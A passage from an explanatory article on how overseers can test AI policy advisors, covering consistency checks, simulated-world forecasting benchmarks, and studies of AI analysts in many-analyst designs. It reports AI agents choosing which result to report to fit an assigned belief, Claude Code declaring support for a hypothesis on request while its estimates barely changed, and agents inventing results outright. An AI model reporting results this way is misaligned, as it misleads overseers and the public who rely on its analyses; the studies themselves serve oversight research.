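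The platform changed its rules for everyone at once, so there was no unaffected group to compare. To make the answer key, Fan and colleagues fitted a statistical model to activity before the change and projected it forward as if the rules had stayed the same. If actual activity was more than 20% above the projection, they counted "increase" as the correct answer. The answer key is therefore itself based on an estimate of what would have happened without the policy.

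Suppose a new rule had no effect, but a big news story doubled the number of corrections in the same fortnight. The answer key would record an increase, and a forecaster who had correctly judged that the rule would do nothing would be marked wrong. Fan and colleagues do not claim that the policies caused the changes. Astra's 66.7% is how often it agreed with the projection about the direction of change, which is a useful skill but not the same as knowing a policy's effect.

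Astra's 17-point lead over the human forecasters is also less certain than it would be with 40 independent questions. The test has eight questions on each of five policies, and the answers for one policy are probably correlated. Each policy makes up 20% of the score, so one or two policies could account for most of the lead.

### Checks that need no answer key

An overseer can also test an advisor without knowing what would really have happened. In a *consistency check*, the overseer asks related questions and checks whether the advisor's probabilities fit together. If the advisor gives a 70% chance that something would have happened, it should give a 30% chance that it would not have, and it should give the same answer when a question is rephrased.

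The table applies this to the French lockdown of autumn 2020, with invented answers. The claim is that hospitals would have admitted at least 30% more patients over four weeks if France had kept its October rules. The overseer asks each question in a separate conversation so the advisor can't see its earlier answers and make new ones match.

| Question, assuming the October rules had stayed | Advisor's answer | What it implies for the claim |
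|---|---|---|
| Would admissions have been at least 30% higher? | 70% | 70% |
| Would hospitals have admitted at least 1.3 times as many patients? | 60% | 60% |
| Would admissions have been less than 30% higher, or no higher? | 40% | 60% |
| Would people have sharply cut their contacts anyway? | 50% | |
| If they had, would admissions have been at least 30% higher? | 20% | |
| If they had not, would admissions have been at least 30% higher? | 80% | 50%, combining the last three answers |

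The last figure comes from weighting the two conditional answers by how likely each condition is:

0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 80% = 50%

The advisor has given 70%, 60% and 50% for the same claim. The gap between 70% and 50% is the most useful to the overseer because it points to a cause. The advisor's conditional answers imply 70% only if the chance of people cutting their contacts anyway is about 17%, but the advisor put that chance at 50% when asked directly. It seems to have given too little weight to voluntary caution in its headline answer, and the overseer can now ask about that.

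*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) measures the size of such contradictions by imagining a trader who exploits them. Let a be the probability of a claim and b the probability of its opposite:

violation = −2 × ln(√(a × (1 − b)) + √((1 − a) × b))

The violation is the profit that the trader can guarantee by correcting the two probabilities so that they add up to one. It is zero if they already do. For the answers of 70% and 40%, it is about 0.01, and the trader's corrected probability for the claim is 65%. If an advisor gave 90% to both a claim and its opposite, the violation would be about 1.02. For a rephrased question, the second answer replaces 1 − b, where b is the probability given to the opposite claim. The calculation uses only the advisor's answers, so it also works for counterfactual claims, such as one about a lockdown that did not happen, even though nobody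 could settle a real bet on them.

Passing these checks does not make an advisor right. Consider one advisor that thinks only government orders change behaviour and another that thinks fear would have done most of the work:

| | Order advisor | Fear advisor |
|---|---|---|
| People would have cut their contacts anyway | 10% | 90% |
| Admissions at least 30% higher if they had | 20% | 20% |
| Admissions at least 30% higher if they had not | 90% | 90% |
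| Admissions at least 30% higher overall | 83% | 27% |
| Admissions less than 30% higher, or no higher | 17% | 73% |

Each advisor's answers are consistent with one another, and both violation scores are zero. Yet one advisor thinks the claim is very probably true and the other thinks it is probably false. Consistency checks can't show which one is right, because the two advisors disagree only about how people would have behaved.

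A developer could also remove contradictions without improving the advisor's knowledge. A simple program could replace 70% and 40% with the trader's corrected probabilities, 65% and 35%. The overseer would then see consistent answers and lose a sign that the advisor was unsure, so it is better to run the checks on the advisor's original answers.

### From a high score to an untried policy

GPT-5.2's score of 96.3% shows that it can recall or work out what researchers found about policies that have been tried. Its claims about untried policies could be right much less often. The benchmark can't measure how often they are right, because its questions are not a random sample of the questions that ministers ask.

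A high score justifies trusting an AI advisor with the parts of the work that resemble the test. GPT-5.3's results support letting it draft an analysis and calculate the estimates, with a person checking the control variables and the choice of design. Good results on Weibo's policies support using a model to suggest which outcomes may rise or fall, but not to decide how much of the change the policy caused.

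Astra's refusals may be the most useful result for an overseer, because it almost never declined a question that could be answered from the data. If Astra receives a full account of the possible causes and concludes that a policy's effect can't be identified from the data, the overseer has good reason to stop asking for a single number. If Astra gives a number instead, the overseer should check which causes are missing from that account.

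## What do tests in simulated worlds show?

Researchers can copy a simulated society at some moment, change one policy in the copy, and let both versions run to see what happens with and without the change. An advisor who has seen only one version says what happened in the other, and the researchers score the claim. A recovery test and the invented data in CausalDS also have known answers, but in a simulated society people or countries react to one another, so a change can have consequences that even the designers didn't expect.

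Most simulations involve chance, so a single pair of runs can mislead. Researchers can repeat a simulation many times under each policy, which they can't do with a real country. Suppose hospitals overflow in 30 of 100 runs with schools open and in 18 of 100 with schools closed. Closing schools seems to lower the risk by 12 percentage points, with a standard error of about 6 points. With 10,000 runs of each version, the standard error would be about 0.6 points.

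### Forecasters in four invented worlds

IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, used this method to test human forecasters in a programme called FOCUS. The agency noted in *Forecasting Counterfactuals in Uncontrolled Settings (FOCUS)* that hardly any research had measured which ways of forecasting counterfactuals are accurate. In the programme, IARPA reports, hundreds of people made predictions about complex simulations.

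Quartz's *how individuals and companies can get better at making decisions* reports the results of the first round, which took place shortly before COVID-19 and used four simulations, including the strategy game Civilization V and an imaginary pandemic called PurplePox. In one Civilization game that the computer played against itself, the Inca had become the strongest empire by turn 500. The forecasters read a report on that game and judged whether the Inca would still have become the strongest if the river around their capital had dried up at the start. The researchers could check the forecasters' answers by rerunning the game without the river.

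Four teams competed. A team of superforecasters, who had scored in the top 2% in earlier tournaments about world events, came first. Its accuracy score was 0.6 standard deviations above that of a control group of students training as intelligence analysts. The company Raytheon BBN selected members of the public and led them through an eight-step process, and this team came second, 0.37 standard deviations above the students. The fourth team did about as well as the students.

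These scores rank the teams, but they don't show how close anyone came to the true effects. They also don't show why the superforecasters won, since that team had more forecasting experience and could also consult Civilization players and epidemiologists. Quartz published its account before any research papers appeared. Widmer, Summerville and colleagues (2021) later presented a poster on pooling several judgements from each team member in a counterfactual forecasting competition, probably FOCUS.

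PurplePox was the hardest of the four simulations. Forecasters received data for one county of a fictional island and had to predict what would have happened on the whole island if schools had closed early. The superforecasters did best. Some epidemiologists also tried, and the psychologist Barbara Mellers, who worked with the superforecasters, called their predictions "way off". The epidemiologists knew the type of model behind PurplePox, so unfamiliarity with this kind of epidemic probably doesn't fully explain their errors. But we don't know how many epidemiologists took part or how they scored, so this is weak evidence that epidemiologists are bad at such predictions.

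### Four artificial societies

DARPA, the US military's research agency, tested social scientists in a programme called Ground Truth. Four teams built artificial societies: a city, a system of regional elections and competing groups, a region facing hurricanes, and a state in civil conflict. Research teams that didn't know how these societies worked then had to explain what caused what, predict what would happen, and prescribe actions to reach a goal such as more friendships or fewer casualties. They repeated these tasks in three phases over 30 months.

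For the first task, each team drew a causal map with an arrow from every cause to its effect. Naugle, Krofcheck and colleagues (2022), in *What can simulation test beds teach us about social science?*, compared these maps with the simulations. For the two main teams, led by the University of Chicago and Johns Hopkins University, between 0% and 43% of the proposed links were real, and the teams found between 0% and 27% of the real links. Yet between 25% and 100% of their prescriptions fell within the acceptable range. The prescription scores cover three societies, because a fault in the conflict simulation prevented scoring.

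| Society and phase | Team | Proposed links that were real | Real links found | Predictions in range | Prescriptions in range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| City, phase 1 | Chicago | 9% | 4% | 17% | 25% |
| City, phase 2 | Johns Hopkins | 27% | 11% | 4% | 100% |
| Hurricanes, phase 1 | Chicago | 23% | 13% | 25% | 87% |
| Elections, phase 3 | Chicago | 34% | 15% | 50% | 33% |
| Elections, phase 3 | Johns Hopkins | 28% | 15% | 75% | 83% |

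Naugle and colleagues found no significant relationship between the amount of data the teams had and their performance on any of the three tasks, although the teams had expected more data to help. In the first two phases, the teams had to request data, much as researchers commission surveys. In the third, they received everything the simulations had generated. But the simulated societies also became more complex from phase to phase, which could have hidden a benefit from the extra data.

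A third team made a cleaner comparison by applying its methods first to the data each main team had collected in phase 1, and then to the full data. With the full data, it found more of the real links in three societies and fewer in the fourth. In the hurricane simulation, for example, the share it found rose from about 15% to 26%. More data may have helped somewhat, but the team still missed roughly three-quarters or more of the links in every society.

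### Good advice from a poor map

One team found only 11% of the links and got 4% of its predictions right, yet its advice worked every time. One reason is that the map score gave a link that barely affected friendships as much weight as the main cause of friendships, so a team could miss most of the map and still know what to change.

The teams could also test their advice. *Does big data serve policy?* (Graziul, Belikov and colleagues, 2022) describes how the Chicago team tried to choose 200 residents of the simulated city who would make the most friends when left alone together. Members of a random group averaged 5.05 friends. The team was allowed four trial runs. Its first three ideas, such as matching the age and income of the whole population, gave averages between 5.87 and 6.36. The fourth, picking people who lived close together and whose households had many friends, gave 15.04. The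 final choice, a variation on the fourth, averaged 14.10.

The team had trial runs, but a minister can't try four lockdowns on the same country and choose the best. Without those runs, the team might well have submitted a group only slightly better than a random one.

Some of the prescription tests may also have been easy. The two main teams had identical scores in five of the nine, despite their different maps, which suggests that scores depended more on the question than on the team. Both teams largely ignored their maps when making predictions and prescriptions. So the results are weak evidence that causal knowledge is unnecessary. In one statistical model, adding a measure of how well the teams had identified the relevant variables greatly improved the explanation of the prescription scores, but the analysts had more than 20 factors to choose from and only 18 scores to explain.

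Choosing a good action also requires less knowledge than estimating what an untried policy would have caused. An advisor can rank the options well and still be badly wrong about the size of their effects, as GPT-4 was when it predicted the results of survey experiments. An AI advisor's record of good recommendations is therefore weak evidence that its estimates of lives saved are accurate.

### Familiar names for unfamiliar things

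Variable names repeatedly misled the Chicago team. The data on the simulated city included a variable called "has Child", so researchers inferred that the city had families. In the simulation, the variable meant only that a person had higher expenses. The designers renamed variables in the second phase to prevent such mistakes.

Other errors came from things that seemed too obvious to investigate. The team saw people enter restaurants and assumed it understood how they satisfied their hunger. It never discovered that the simulation had a separate process for eating, which was crucial to how disease spread. In the conflict simulation, the researchers assumed that people had stable goals, but their goals changed with their experiences.

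This could be a bigger problem for a language model, which has learned from an enormous amount of text what words like "child" and "lockdown" usually mean. For example, GPT-4o judged a drink by its name, regardless of the data. A government's dataset can mislead in the same way, because "schools closed" may include places where younger children still attended. An overseer should have the advisor state how each important variable was measured, then check a few of those statements against the data's documentation.

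Graziul and colleagues also recommend letting people with different methods compete. Most methods failed when the team used them alone. In the friendship task, a researcher trained in social theory helped develop the first three ideas, and a colleague trained in spatial analysis supplied the fourth. The team had also opened the task to an online community of programmers. One of them had independently proposed a similar kind of clustering, which gave the team the confidence to keep its own.

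This account is useful, but it comes from the team that did the work, and nobody reran the project with a single method for comparison. The Johns Hopkins team also mixed methods, and both teams averaged about 65% across the nine prescription tests. The friendship task still shows why rival ideas need a real test. Before the trial runs, the team had no good way to know that the fourth idea would do more than twice as well as the others.

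### Changing one thing in a game

FOCUS and Ground Truth mainly tested people. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) tests language models in a similar way, using Freeciv, an open-source game modelled on the Civilization series. Karger was one of the superforecasters in FOCUS.

The computer plays all sides. At turn 60, the model receives a report on each civilisation's cities, money, technology, territory and wars, and answers questions about turns 90 to 270. A question might be whether Komi, a civilisation with 19 cities, will have more than 25 by turn 240. Because the games are new, no model can have read the answers. The nine models in the main comparison correctly answered nearly all questions about the report's contents, so misreading it can't explain most of their errors.

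For yes-or-no questions, the benchmark uses the Brier score, which is the average of

(forecast probability − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. A forecast of 90% scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't, so confident mistakes are costly. Someone who always answers 50% scores exactly 0.25.

The nine models scored between 0.220 (GPT-5.1) and 0.313 (Gemini 2.5 Flash), so some did worse than always answering 50% would have. On average, the models beat that baseline at turn 90 (0.205) but not at turn 270 (0.264). These models are about a year old or older, and current ones may do better.

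The models were particularly bad at forecasting collapses. For each civilisation's future treasury, they gave a low value that the treasury should fall below only 10% of the time. At the last two dates, about half of the outcomes were below it. The companion paper *Is Capability a Liability?* (2026) argues that more capable models make worse forecasts when it matters most. It warns against overconfidence that a pattern will continue through shocks such as war and conquest. A minister mostly wants advice about shocks, so an advisor's average score over calm and turbulent periods may overstate how useful it would be.

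Lee and colleagues also copied saved games and changed one thing in the copy. In one test they switched a civilisation's government to a republic, and in the other they added 500 gold to its treasury. By making the change themselves, they avoided the bias that would arise if richer civilisations were more likely to become republics.

The model forecasts once without knowing about the change and once after learning of it. The researchers score both forecasts against what happened in the changed game. In terms of Brier scores:

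intervention gain = score of the forecast made without the news − score of the forecast made with it

A positive gain means that the news moved the forecast towards the truth. All nine models had positive average gains, from 0.029 to 0.057 for the republic and from 0.013 to 0.062 for the gold. So the models made some use of the information, but the gains were small compared with their overall errors.

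A gain also doesn't show that a model can predict the effect of the change. Suppose a civilisation will win a war with or without the extra gold. A model gives the victory a probability of 30%, then 60% when given the information about the gold. The score improves from 0.49 to 0.16, a gain of 0.33, although the gold made no difference to the war. To test a counterfactual claim, the researchers would also need the model's forecast for the unchanged game. They could then compare the difference between its two forecasts with the difference between the outcomes of the two games, averaged over many runs. Lee and colleagues propose such repeated runs for future versions.

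### A score worse than 50-50

The placebo control used Claude Opus 4.5, which wasn't among the nine models. The model's ordinary forecasts scored 0.169, and adding a condition that changed nothing left the score almost the same, at 0.165. When the condition was the real switch to a republic, the score worsened to 0.360. Lee and colleagues conclude that conditional wording alone does not explain the shift.

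A score of 0.360 is much worse than the 0.25 for always answering 50%, so Opus must have been confidently wrong on many questions. If every forecast had been either 90% or 10%, a score of 0.169 would mean that it gave the wrong answer the higher probability on about 20% of the questions, and a score of 0.360 would mean that it did so on about 44%.

The researchers give no further cause, and two opposite explanations are possible. They don't state whether the 0.169 comes from the original game or the changed one.

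If it comes from the changed game, Opus's forecasts for that game were fairly accurate until they took the republic into account, and then they shifted too far. They may have assumed that a republic would bring wealth and growth, as a guide to the game might suggest. But a computer player that follows fixed rules could have managed the republic badly or abandoned it.

If the 0.169 comes from the original game, Opus may have reacted too little. Its ordinary forecasts might have scored 0.40 in the changed game, so 0.360 would be a gain of 0.04. That is close to the other models' gains, so this explanation fits them better. It would also make the placebo control less informative, because the changed game might have been harder to predict.

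Scoring the forecasts with and without the news in both games would show which explanation is right. The answer matters for policy because an advisor that overreacts will overestimate what a lockdown achieves, and one that underreacts will underestimate it. Lee and colleagues describe these tests as demonstrations, not a full benchmark of interventions, and one model's result in a pilot is not enough to establish a general tendency in either direction.

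### From a simulation to a society

Some skills could plausibly carry over from simulated worlds to real ones, though knowledge of what a republic does in Freeciv is useless outside the game. Before reading one of the Civilization reports, Karger looked at 50 earlier games to see how often each outcome occurred, and then adjusted for the details of the case. That habit is useful for almost any forecast, as is giving a wide range when a war could overturn the trend.

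The designers also decide which causes exist. The hurricanes in Ground Truth followed fixed parameters, and people in the simulated city always knew the time without looking at a clock. Such simplifications become a problem when an advisor gets credit for sharing them. In one of the two invented epidemics, only orders changed behaviour, so a lockdown prevented 101,500 infections. In the other it prevented 4,300, because fear would have caused most of the change in behaviour anyway. If a designer builds only the first epidemic, an advisor that ignores fear gets a perfect score, but the score shows only that the advisor agrees with the designer.

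An overseer could ask for tests in both kinds of world that don't reveal which kind the advisor is in. Lee and colleagues suggest adding epidemic simulations to their benchmark, which would make such tests fairly easy to set up.

Some evidence suggests that forecasting skill in Freeciv carries over to real events. Across 30 models, those that did better on ordinary Freeciv questions also tended to do better on ForecastBench, which uses questions about real events. The rank correlation was 0.43 overall, with 0.63 for turn 90, 0.17 for turn 210 and 0.48 for turn 270. But Freeciv scores had a similar correlation, 0.48, with a general index of AI capability, so the link with ForecastBench may mean only that better models are better at most things. That link also concerns only forecasts without any intervention, and Lee and colleagues report no such correlation for intervention gains.

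The superforecasters' success in FOCUS is evidence of transfer in the other direction, from real events to simulations. Don Moore, a psychologist at Berkeley who studies overconfidence, doubted even then that their skills would generalise widely, because in his research people who overcame overconfidence in one area did not necessarily overcome it in another. Tetlock, who worked on FOCUS, is only slightly more hopeful. In 80,000 Hours' *Phil Tetlock on predicting catastrophes*, he says such training transfers modestly and advises people to practise on questions close to the ones they care about.

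His later work on real history shows how little FOCUS could settle. In *Did Sino-American Relations Have to Deteriorate?*, Scoblic, Karvetski and Tetlock (2021) cite research on simulated worlds as further evidence that top forecasters can give well-calibrated probabilities. But they had no "gold standard" for judging counterfactuals about American policy towards China, so they estimated how much a different past would change experts' beliefs about the present and future. For example, if Taiwan had prepared more for its defence, the most worried experts would have lowered their estimated chance of a Chinese attack from 39% to 32%. Scoblic and colleagues acknowledge that this measures beliefs rather than what would have happened.

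Randomised trials offer a better way to test transfer. Researchers could give the same AI systems simulated interventions and new trials like those Vivalt used, and see whether the systems that estimate effects best in the simulations also do so in the trials. The comparison should adjust for general capability, or it could have the same problem as the Freeciv correlation. If a link remained, simulated worlds would be a quick way to screen advisors for policies small enough to randomise. Whether the link held for a national lockdown would still be a matter of judgement.

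## Was the reported answer picked from many?

An AI advisor can do well in trials and simulations and still mislead an overseer about a real policy. It might run a hundred defensible analyses of the data and report the one that best suits the government's view. *Intelligence Without Integrity* (2026) distinguishes an analyst's intelligence, the ability to find the truth, from integrity, which fails when something other than the evidence shapes the conclusion. Benchmarks with known answers mostly measure intelligence.

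If a policy had no effect and an analyst ran 100 independent tests at the usual 5% threshold, the chance of finding at least one "significant" effect would be 1 − 0.95^100, or about 99%. Analyses of a single dataset overlap, so the real chance is lower, but it can still be far above 5%.

### Seventy-three teams and one survey

In a 2022 study by the sociologist Nate Breznau and his colleagues, 73 research teams used the same data to test the hypothesis that immigration reduces public support for social policy. The data came from an international survey that asks people whether their government should provide things such as jobs, health care and housing. The teams' estimates ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive. In *AI Coding Agents Rival Human Methodological Diversity in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues drew 20 of the teams at random. Among these, the average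 team had 22% of its estimates significantly negative and 19% significantly positive.

Breznau and the economist George Borjas later compared the teams by what they had believed beforehand. Anti-immigration teams tended to find that immigration lowers support for welfare, and pro-immigration teams that it raises support. Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, put the average gap between the two groups at 2.8 percentage points of support for each extra percentage point of immigrants. They counted a team as anti-immigration if it had strongly believed the hypothesis that immigration weakens support for welfare, but someone can believe that and still favour immigration.

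Researchers have drawn different conclusions about the role of beliefs from the work of the 73 teams. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026) cites the original 2022 study as finding only a weak link between beliefs and results. It cites the same finding from a study in which 29 teams tested whether football referees give more red cards to players with dark skin. The 73 teams also already held their beliefs before the study, and those who believed the hypothesis may have differed from the others in training or experience.

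### Giving an agent a belief

Researchers can assign beliefs to AI agents. Miao and colleagues chose four disputed questions: the effects of immigration on support for welfare, coffee on health, social media on teenagers' mental health, and gut bacteria on body weight. For each question, they wrote short descriptions of two scientists with opposing beliefs and gave each description to 20 agents running Claude Sonnet 4.6. All the agents on a question received the same data and the same instruction to analyse it rigorously, and none were told what to find. Each agent fitted ten specifications in each of ten rounds and could see its earlier results. It then chose one of the 100 specifications as its finding.

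On immigration, the two groups' average findings differed by 2.0 percentage points, 72% of the human gap. Opposing beliefs also produced different findings on the other three questions.

Miao and colleagues then shuffled the immigration figures among countries and survey years, which breaks any real link with attitudes to welfare. The two groups still differed by 0.8 points. Because both groups analysed the same shuffled data, the gap must have come from their choices, not from a chance link in the data.

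Statistical significance did not protect against picking one answer from many. Researchers often report a Z-statistic, the estimate divided by its standard error, and usually call a result significant when Z is above about 2 or below about −2. The average Z-statistics of the two groups of agents differed by 5.7, compared with 0.6 for the human teams. The agents' findings differed slightly less between groups than the humans' did, but they looked much more certain. Each agent analysis took about 15 minutes and cost $1.68.

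Miao and colleagues still found a gap when they required every agent to estimate the same precisely defined quantity. The gap also remained when they replaced Claude with GPT-5.4.

The descriptions were fairly forceful, however. They told the agent to approach the analysis from its stated perspective and to trust its own judgement about which findings were credible. Every round also began with a reminder of that perspective. A minister's office might mention its view only once, but an official who works with an advisor for weeks could easily repeat it more often than these prompts did.

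### How the gap grew

Because the agents logged everything they tried, Miao and colleagues could see where the bias arose. In the first round, agents with opposing beliefs got nearly identical results. Their results diverged over the next nine rounds, as the agents explored different kinds of analysis, and diverged further when each agent chose which result to report.

Two agents working on the immigration question found almost the same small negative effect in a simple regression. The anti-immigration agent noted that more immigration went with less support for welfare. The pro-immigration agent suspected that differences between countries explained the result and decided to adjust for them. This was reasonable, but the other agent had no reason to look for a problem in a result it expected.

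The choice of immigration measure influenced the results most. Specifications that used the share of immigrants already living in a country mostly gave negative effects, while those that used the number arriving more often gave positive ones. The pro-immigration agents had about twice the odds of using arrivals.

Separating biased exploration from biased reporting is useful, as an invented example shows. Two advisors estimate how much a lockdown reduced deaths, one expecting a large effect and the other a small one.

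| | Expects a large effect | Expects a small effect | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the first ten analyses | 20% | 20% | 0 points |
| Average of the last ten analyses | 27% | 17% | 10 points |
| Reported result | 38% | 8% | 30 points |

Exploration accounts for 10 points of the final gap and the choice of what to report accounts for the other 20. If each advisor reported the average of its last ten analyses, the final gap would shrink to 10 points. An overseer who asks for every result the advisor obtained will therefore still see a biased set if the advisor looked mainly where it expected to find support.

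### What reviewers could see

After an AI system had checked and, where necessary, repaired the statistical inference in the agents' 160 reports, a different AI model reviewed them all and passed 137, or 86%. The gaps reported above come only from reports that passed. Miao and colleagues also had people with PhD-level training in statistics review 40 of the reports, three people to each, without telling them that AI agents had written the reports. At least two of the three reviewers passed 31 of the 40, or 78%. Reports from both sides of each question passed.

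Miao and colleagues conclude that the opposing findings came from sound analyses. The reviews are weak evidence for this, because the human reviewers hardly agreed on which reports were faulty. On average, each reviewer passed 69% of the reports, and the agreement score was 0.30, where 1 is perfect. Those figures imply that a pair of reviewers gave the same verdict on roughly 60% of reports, while two people who each passed 69% at random would agree on about 57%. The AI reviewer agreed with the human majority on 70% of reports, while two reviewers who each passed three-quarters at random would agree on 62.5%.

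The reviewers saw only a summary of the chosen specification, about as detailed as one in a published paper, and not the other 99. They were instructed not to fail an analysis for limitations that any reasonable analysis of the data would share. A study of lockdowns could therefore pass while ignoring voluntary caution, if the data contained no measure of it.

A reviewer who sees the whole process can catch more. Bertran and colleagues had an AI auditor read the full transcript of every run, including the code and intermediate results. In pilot runs, some agents invented their results entirely, and others recalled published findings instead of analysing the data. The auditor rejected 21% to 23% of runs by agents that were not pressed to support the hypothesis, and more than half of runs by agents told to look for support. Excluding the rejected runs narrowed the differences between the groups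 but did not remove them.

The auditor, Claude Sonnet 4.5, was also one of the four models tested. When there was no pressure, it rejected only 3% to 8% of its own runs, a smaller share than for any other model. That may be because Sonnet was the best analyst of the four, but an overseer would do better to use an auditor from a different developer.

### Why the studies disagree about beliefs

Bertran and colleagues had AI agents run about 5,000 analyses of three datasets, always with a fixed estimand. Some prompts described the hypothesis as plausible or implausible, and others told the agent to look for support. *Do Claude Code and Codex p-hack?* (2026), by Samuel Asher and his co-authors, also examines pressure on AI analysts. According to Miao and colleagues, both studies found that explicit pressure could inflate estimates, while a hint about direction had modest effects.

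Alizadeh and colleagues used the same immigration data to test two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code (running Opus 4.7) and OpenAI's Codex (running GPT-5.5), with 20 runs of each agent per condition. In one condition the prompt gave the agent an anti-immigration belief, and in another it asked for results that fitted the hypothesis.

| Study | Belief or expectation | Effect of the belief | Effect of an instruction to find support |
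|---|---|---|---|
| Miao and colleagues | Opposing beliefs, repeated every round | Different average findings on all four questions | Not tested |
| Bertran and colleagues | Hypothesis described as plausible or implausible | Modest | Under the strongest pressure, support for the hypothesis was 34 to 66 points higher than among sceptical agents |
| Alizadeh and colleagues | One belief, compared with none | No clear change in estimates or verdicts | Claude Code supported the hypothesis in 90% of runs instead of 10%; Codex in 25% instead of 15% |

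The results on beliefs conflict less than they seem. Miao and colleagues compared two opposing beliefs, which should produce about twice the gap that comparing one belief with none would. They also reminded the agents of their beliefs before every round. Most importantly, they measured the single result that each agent chose to report, whereas Alizadeh and colleagues averaged over all the estimates in a run. Such an average can reveal biased exploration but not a biased choice of what to report.

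The runs were also too few to rule out a moderate effect. Claude Code supported the hypothesis in 5 of 20 runs with the anti-immigration belief and 2 of 20 without it, a difference that could be chance or a real increase. The studies used different models, and none covers the newest ones, so an overseer should test the model in use.

When Claude Code was told to find support for the hypothesis, its written conclusions changed from rejecting the hypothesis to supporting it, but its estimates barely changed. The share of estimates that were significantly negative rose from 19% to 26% in the average run, which is within the range of chance. An overseer who read only the summary would have got the opposite answer from nearly the same numbers.

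Alizadeh and colleagues attribute the swing mostly to missing rules. With the instruction, 12 of Claude Code's 20 plans did not state what results would count as support, compared with 9 of 20 without the instruction. But missing rules can't be the whole explanation. Claude Code declared support in 18 of the runs with the instruction, so at least 6 of the 8 runs with a rule must have ended in support. Without the instruction, none of the 11 runs with a rule ended in support. Some of the rules written under the instruction were easier to satisfy, and only 2 of the 20 conclusions quoted a rule from the plan. A rule is therefore more useful if the overseer approves it beforehand and someone other than the advisor applies it.

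### Agents with nothing to prove

Agents can disagree widely even when nobody gives them a belief. In *Nonstandard Errors in AI Agents*, Gao and Xiao (2026) gave 150 Claude agents ten years of trading data for a large American investment fund and asked six questions about how the market had changed, including whether daily trading volume had risen or fallen. Ninety agents measured volume in dollars and found that it had risen by about 6% a year, while 60 counted shares and found that it had fallen by about 5% a year. Both answers could be right because the fund's price had roughly doubled. The question didn't specify the estimand, and each agent chose one without asking.

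Different models filled such gaps differently. To judge whether the market had become more efficient, 87% of the agents running Sonnet 4.6 measured how well past price movements predict later ones, while every agent running Opus 4.6 compared price variation over shorter and longer intervals. A ministry that runs one model a hundred times may therefore get similar answers because that model tends to use the same method each time.

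Gao and Xiao then tried two kinds of feedback. Written reviews from two AI reviewers led 42% of the agents to change the name of their measure, but the answers varied as much as before. Each agent then saw the five highest-rated reports, and the variation fell sharply on some questions, including by 98% on the question about the size of the gap between buying and selling prices.

That agreement is weak evidence. On trading volume, where the top reports used different measures, 78 of the 90 agents that had used dollars switched to shares, and 41 of the 60 that had used shares switched to dollars. Gao and Xiao call this "imitation without understanding". Agreement is better evidence when the agents have not seen each other's work, which takes some care to arrange. In a trial run, the agents could read one another's files until the researchers isolated them.

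### How unusual is the reported result?

Miao and colleagues propose a measure of how far a reported result lies from what other defensible analyses of the same data would give. They call it the m-value, short for multiverse value. To calculate it, they have many AI agents analyse the data, discard the analyses that fail review, and compare the reported result with the rest:

m = 2 × the smaller of (share of analyses with a result at or below the reported one) and (share with a result at or above it)

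An m-value measures how often other analyses of the same data would produce a result as extreme as the reported one. It differs from a p-value, which measures how often the same analysis would produce such a result from new data if there were no effect.

Suppose an advisor reports that a lockdown reduced deaths by 40%, and the overseer collects 200 other analyses of the same data. If 4 of them find a reduction of 40% or more, the m-value is 2 × 4/200 = 0.04. If the advisor had reported a 20% reduction, and 90 of the 200 analyses had found at least that much, the m-value would be 0.90. When analysts report typical results, about 5% of m-values should fall below 0.05.

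For the human teams in the immigration study, 13.5% did. The figure was 40% among the teams' statistically significant results and 16.7% among the agents' significant results. Miao and colleagues built the comparison set from 4,392 analyses by agents with anti-immigration, pro-immigration or no stated beliefs, for about $100. The middle 95% of these estimates spanned a range 2.8 times as wide as the average confidence interval of a single analysis. On this question, the choice of analysis created more uncertainty than the limited data did.

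They consider the human figures consistent with substantial selective reporting. But the human teams may have made choices that AI agents rarely make, and unusual choices can produce results in the tails even if nobody selected them for their results. About 20% of the human analyses used a type of model that the agents never produced. In a separate experiment on the same question, Alizadeh and colleagues found 32 choices that appeared in human analyses but in none by either agent, such as including certain Eastern European countries.

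The main weakness of the m-value is that it depends on which analyses the sampling agents consider plausible, and in what proportions. Half of Gao and Xiao's Sonnet agents measured trading volume by counting shares, but only a fifth of their Opus agents did, so a claim that volume had fallen would look ordinary among the Sonnet analyses and much less so among the Opus ones.

The same could happen with lockdowns. Suppose 30% of analyses that ignore voluntary caution find that lockdowns cut deaths by at least 40%, and none of the analyses that account for it do.

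| Share of sampled analyses that ignore caution | Share finding at least 40% | m-value of a reported 40% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3% | 0.06 |
| 50% | 15% | 0.30 |
| 95% | 28.5% | 0.57 |

The data and the claim are the same in every row. If nearly all the agents ignore caution, a biased estimate looks typical and a better one could look suspicious. This could easily happen, because agents learn from published work, and Feng and Bilinski found that most leading difference-in-differences papers on COVID-19 used the outcome that requires the strictest assumptions.

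Miao and colleagues rebuilt the comparison set with GPT-5.4, and 93% of the human results stayed on the same side of the 0.05 threshold, so the m-values did not depend much on which of the two models they used. The two models could still share a bias, and Bertran and colleagues warn that AI analysts may have common blind spots from their training data. An overseer can reduce this risk by having specialists list the analyses they consider plausible before the agents start, and checking that the comparison set includes them.

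### A league table of policy evaluations

These problems arise in practice with Project APE, the automated system that writes policy evaluations, run by the Social Catalyst Lab at the University of Zurich. Its agents find public data, analyse them and write complete papers. *Following the Crowd* (Zampa, 2026) reports that they had produced 1,000 papers by 13 April 2026. The lab publishes the papers with their code, intermediate versions and failures.

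An AI judge, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, compares the papers two at a time, and the results are used to rank them by Elo rating. The tournament also includes papers from leading economics journals. The 41 human papers had an average rating of 1,743, and the 981 AI papers that had been compared at least once averaged 1,263. Under the usual Elo formula, a paper with the average human rating would win about 94% of comparisons with a paper at the average AI rating.

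The ranking measures which papers this judge prefers. The judge is sensibly instructed to reward new questions, credible identification and openness about limitations, and to penalise failed placebo tests. But the score uses no ground truth, and the judge reads only the finished paper, so it can't penalise a failed placebo test that the paper leaves out. Using the ranking to select or train the agents could therefore favour agents that leave out failed tests.

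Zampa tested whether the ranking favours familiar topics by measuring how closely each paper's abstract resembled 1.67 million other economics abstracts. Among the AI papers, an increase of one standard deviation in familiarity went with 45 more Elo points, enough to raise the chance of winning an even match to about 56%. Among the human papers, it went with 11 more points, which could easily be due to chance.

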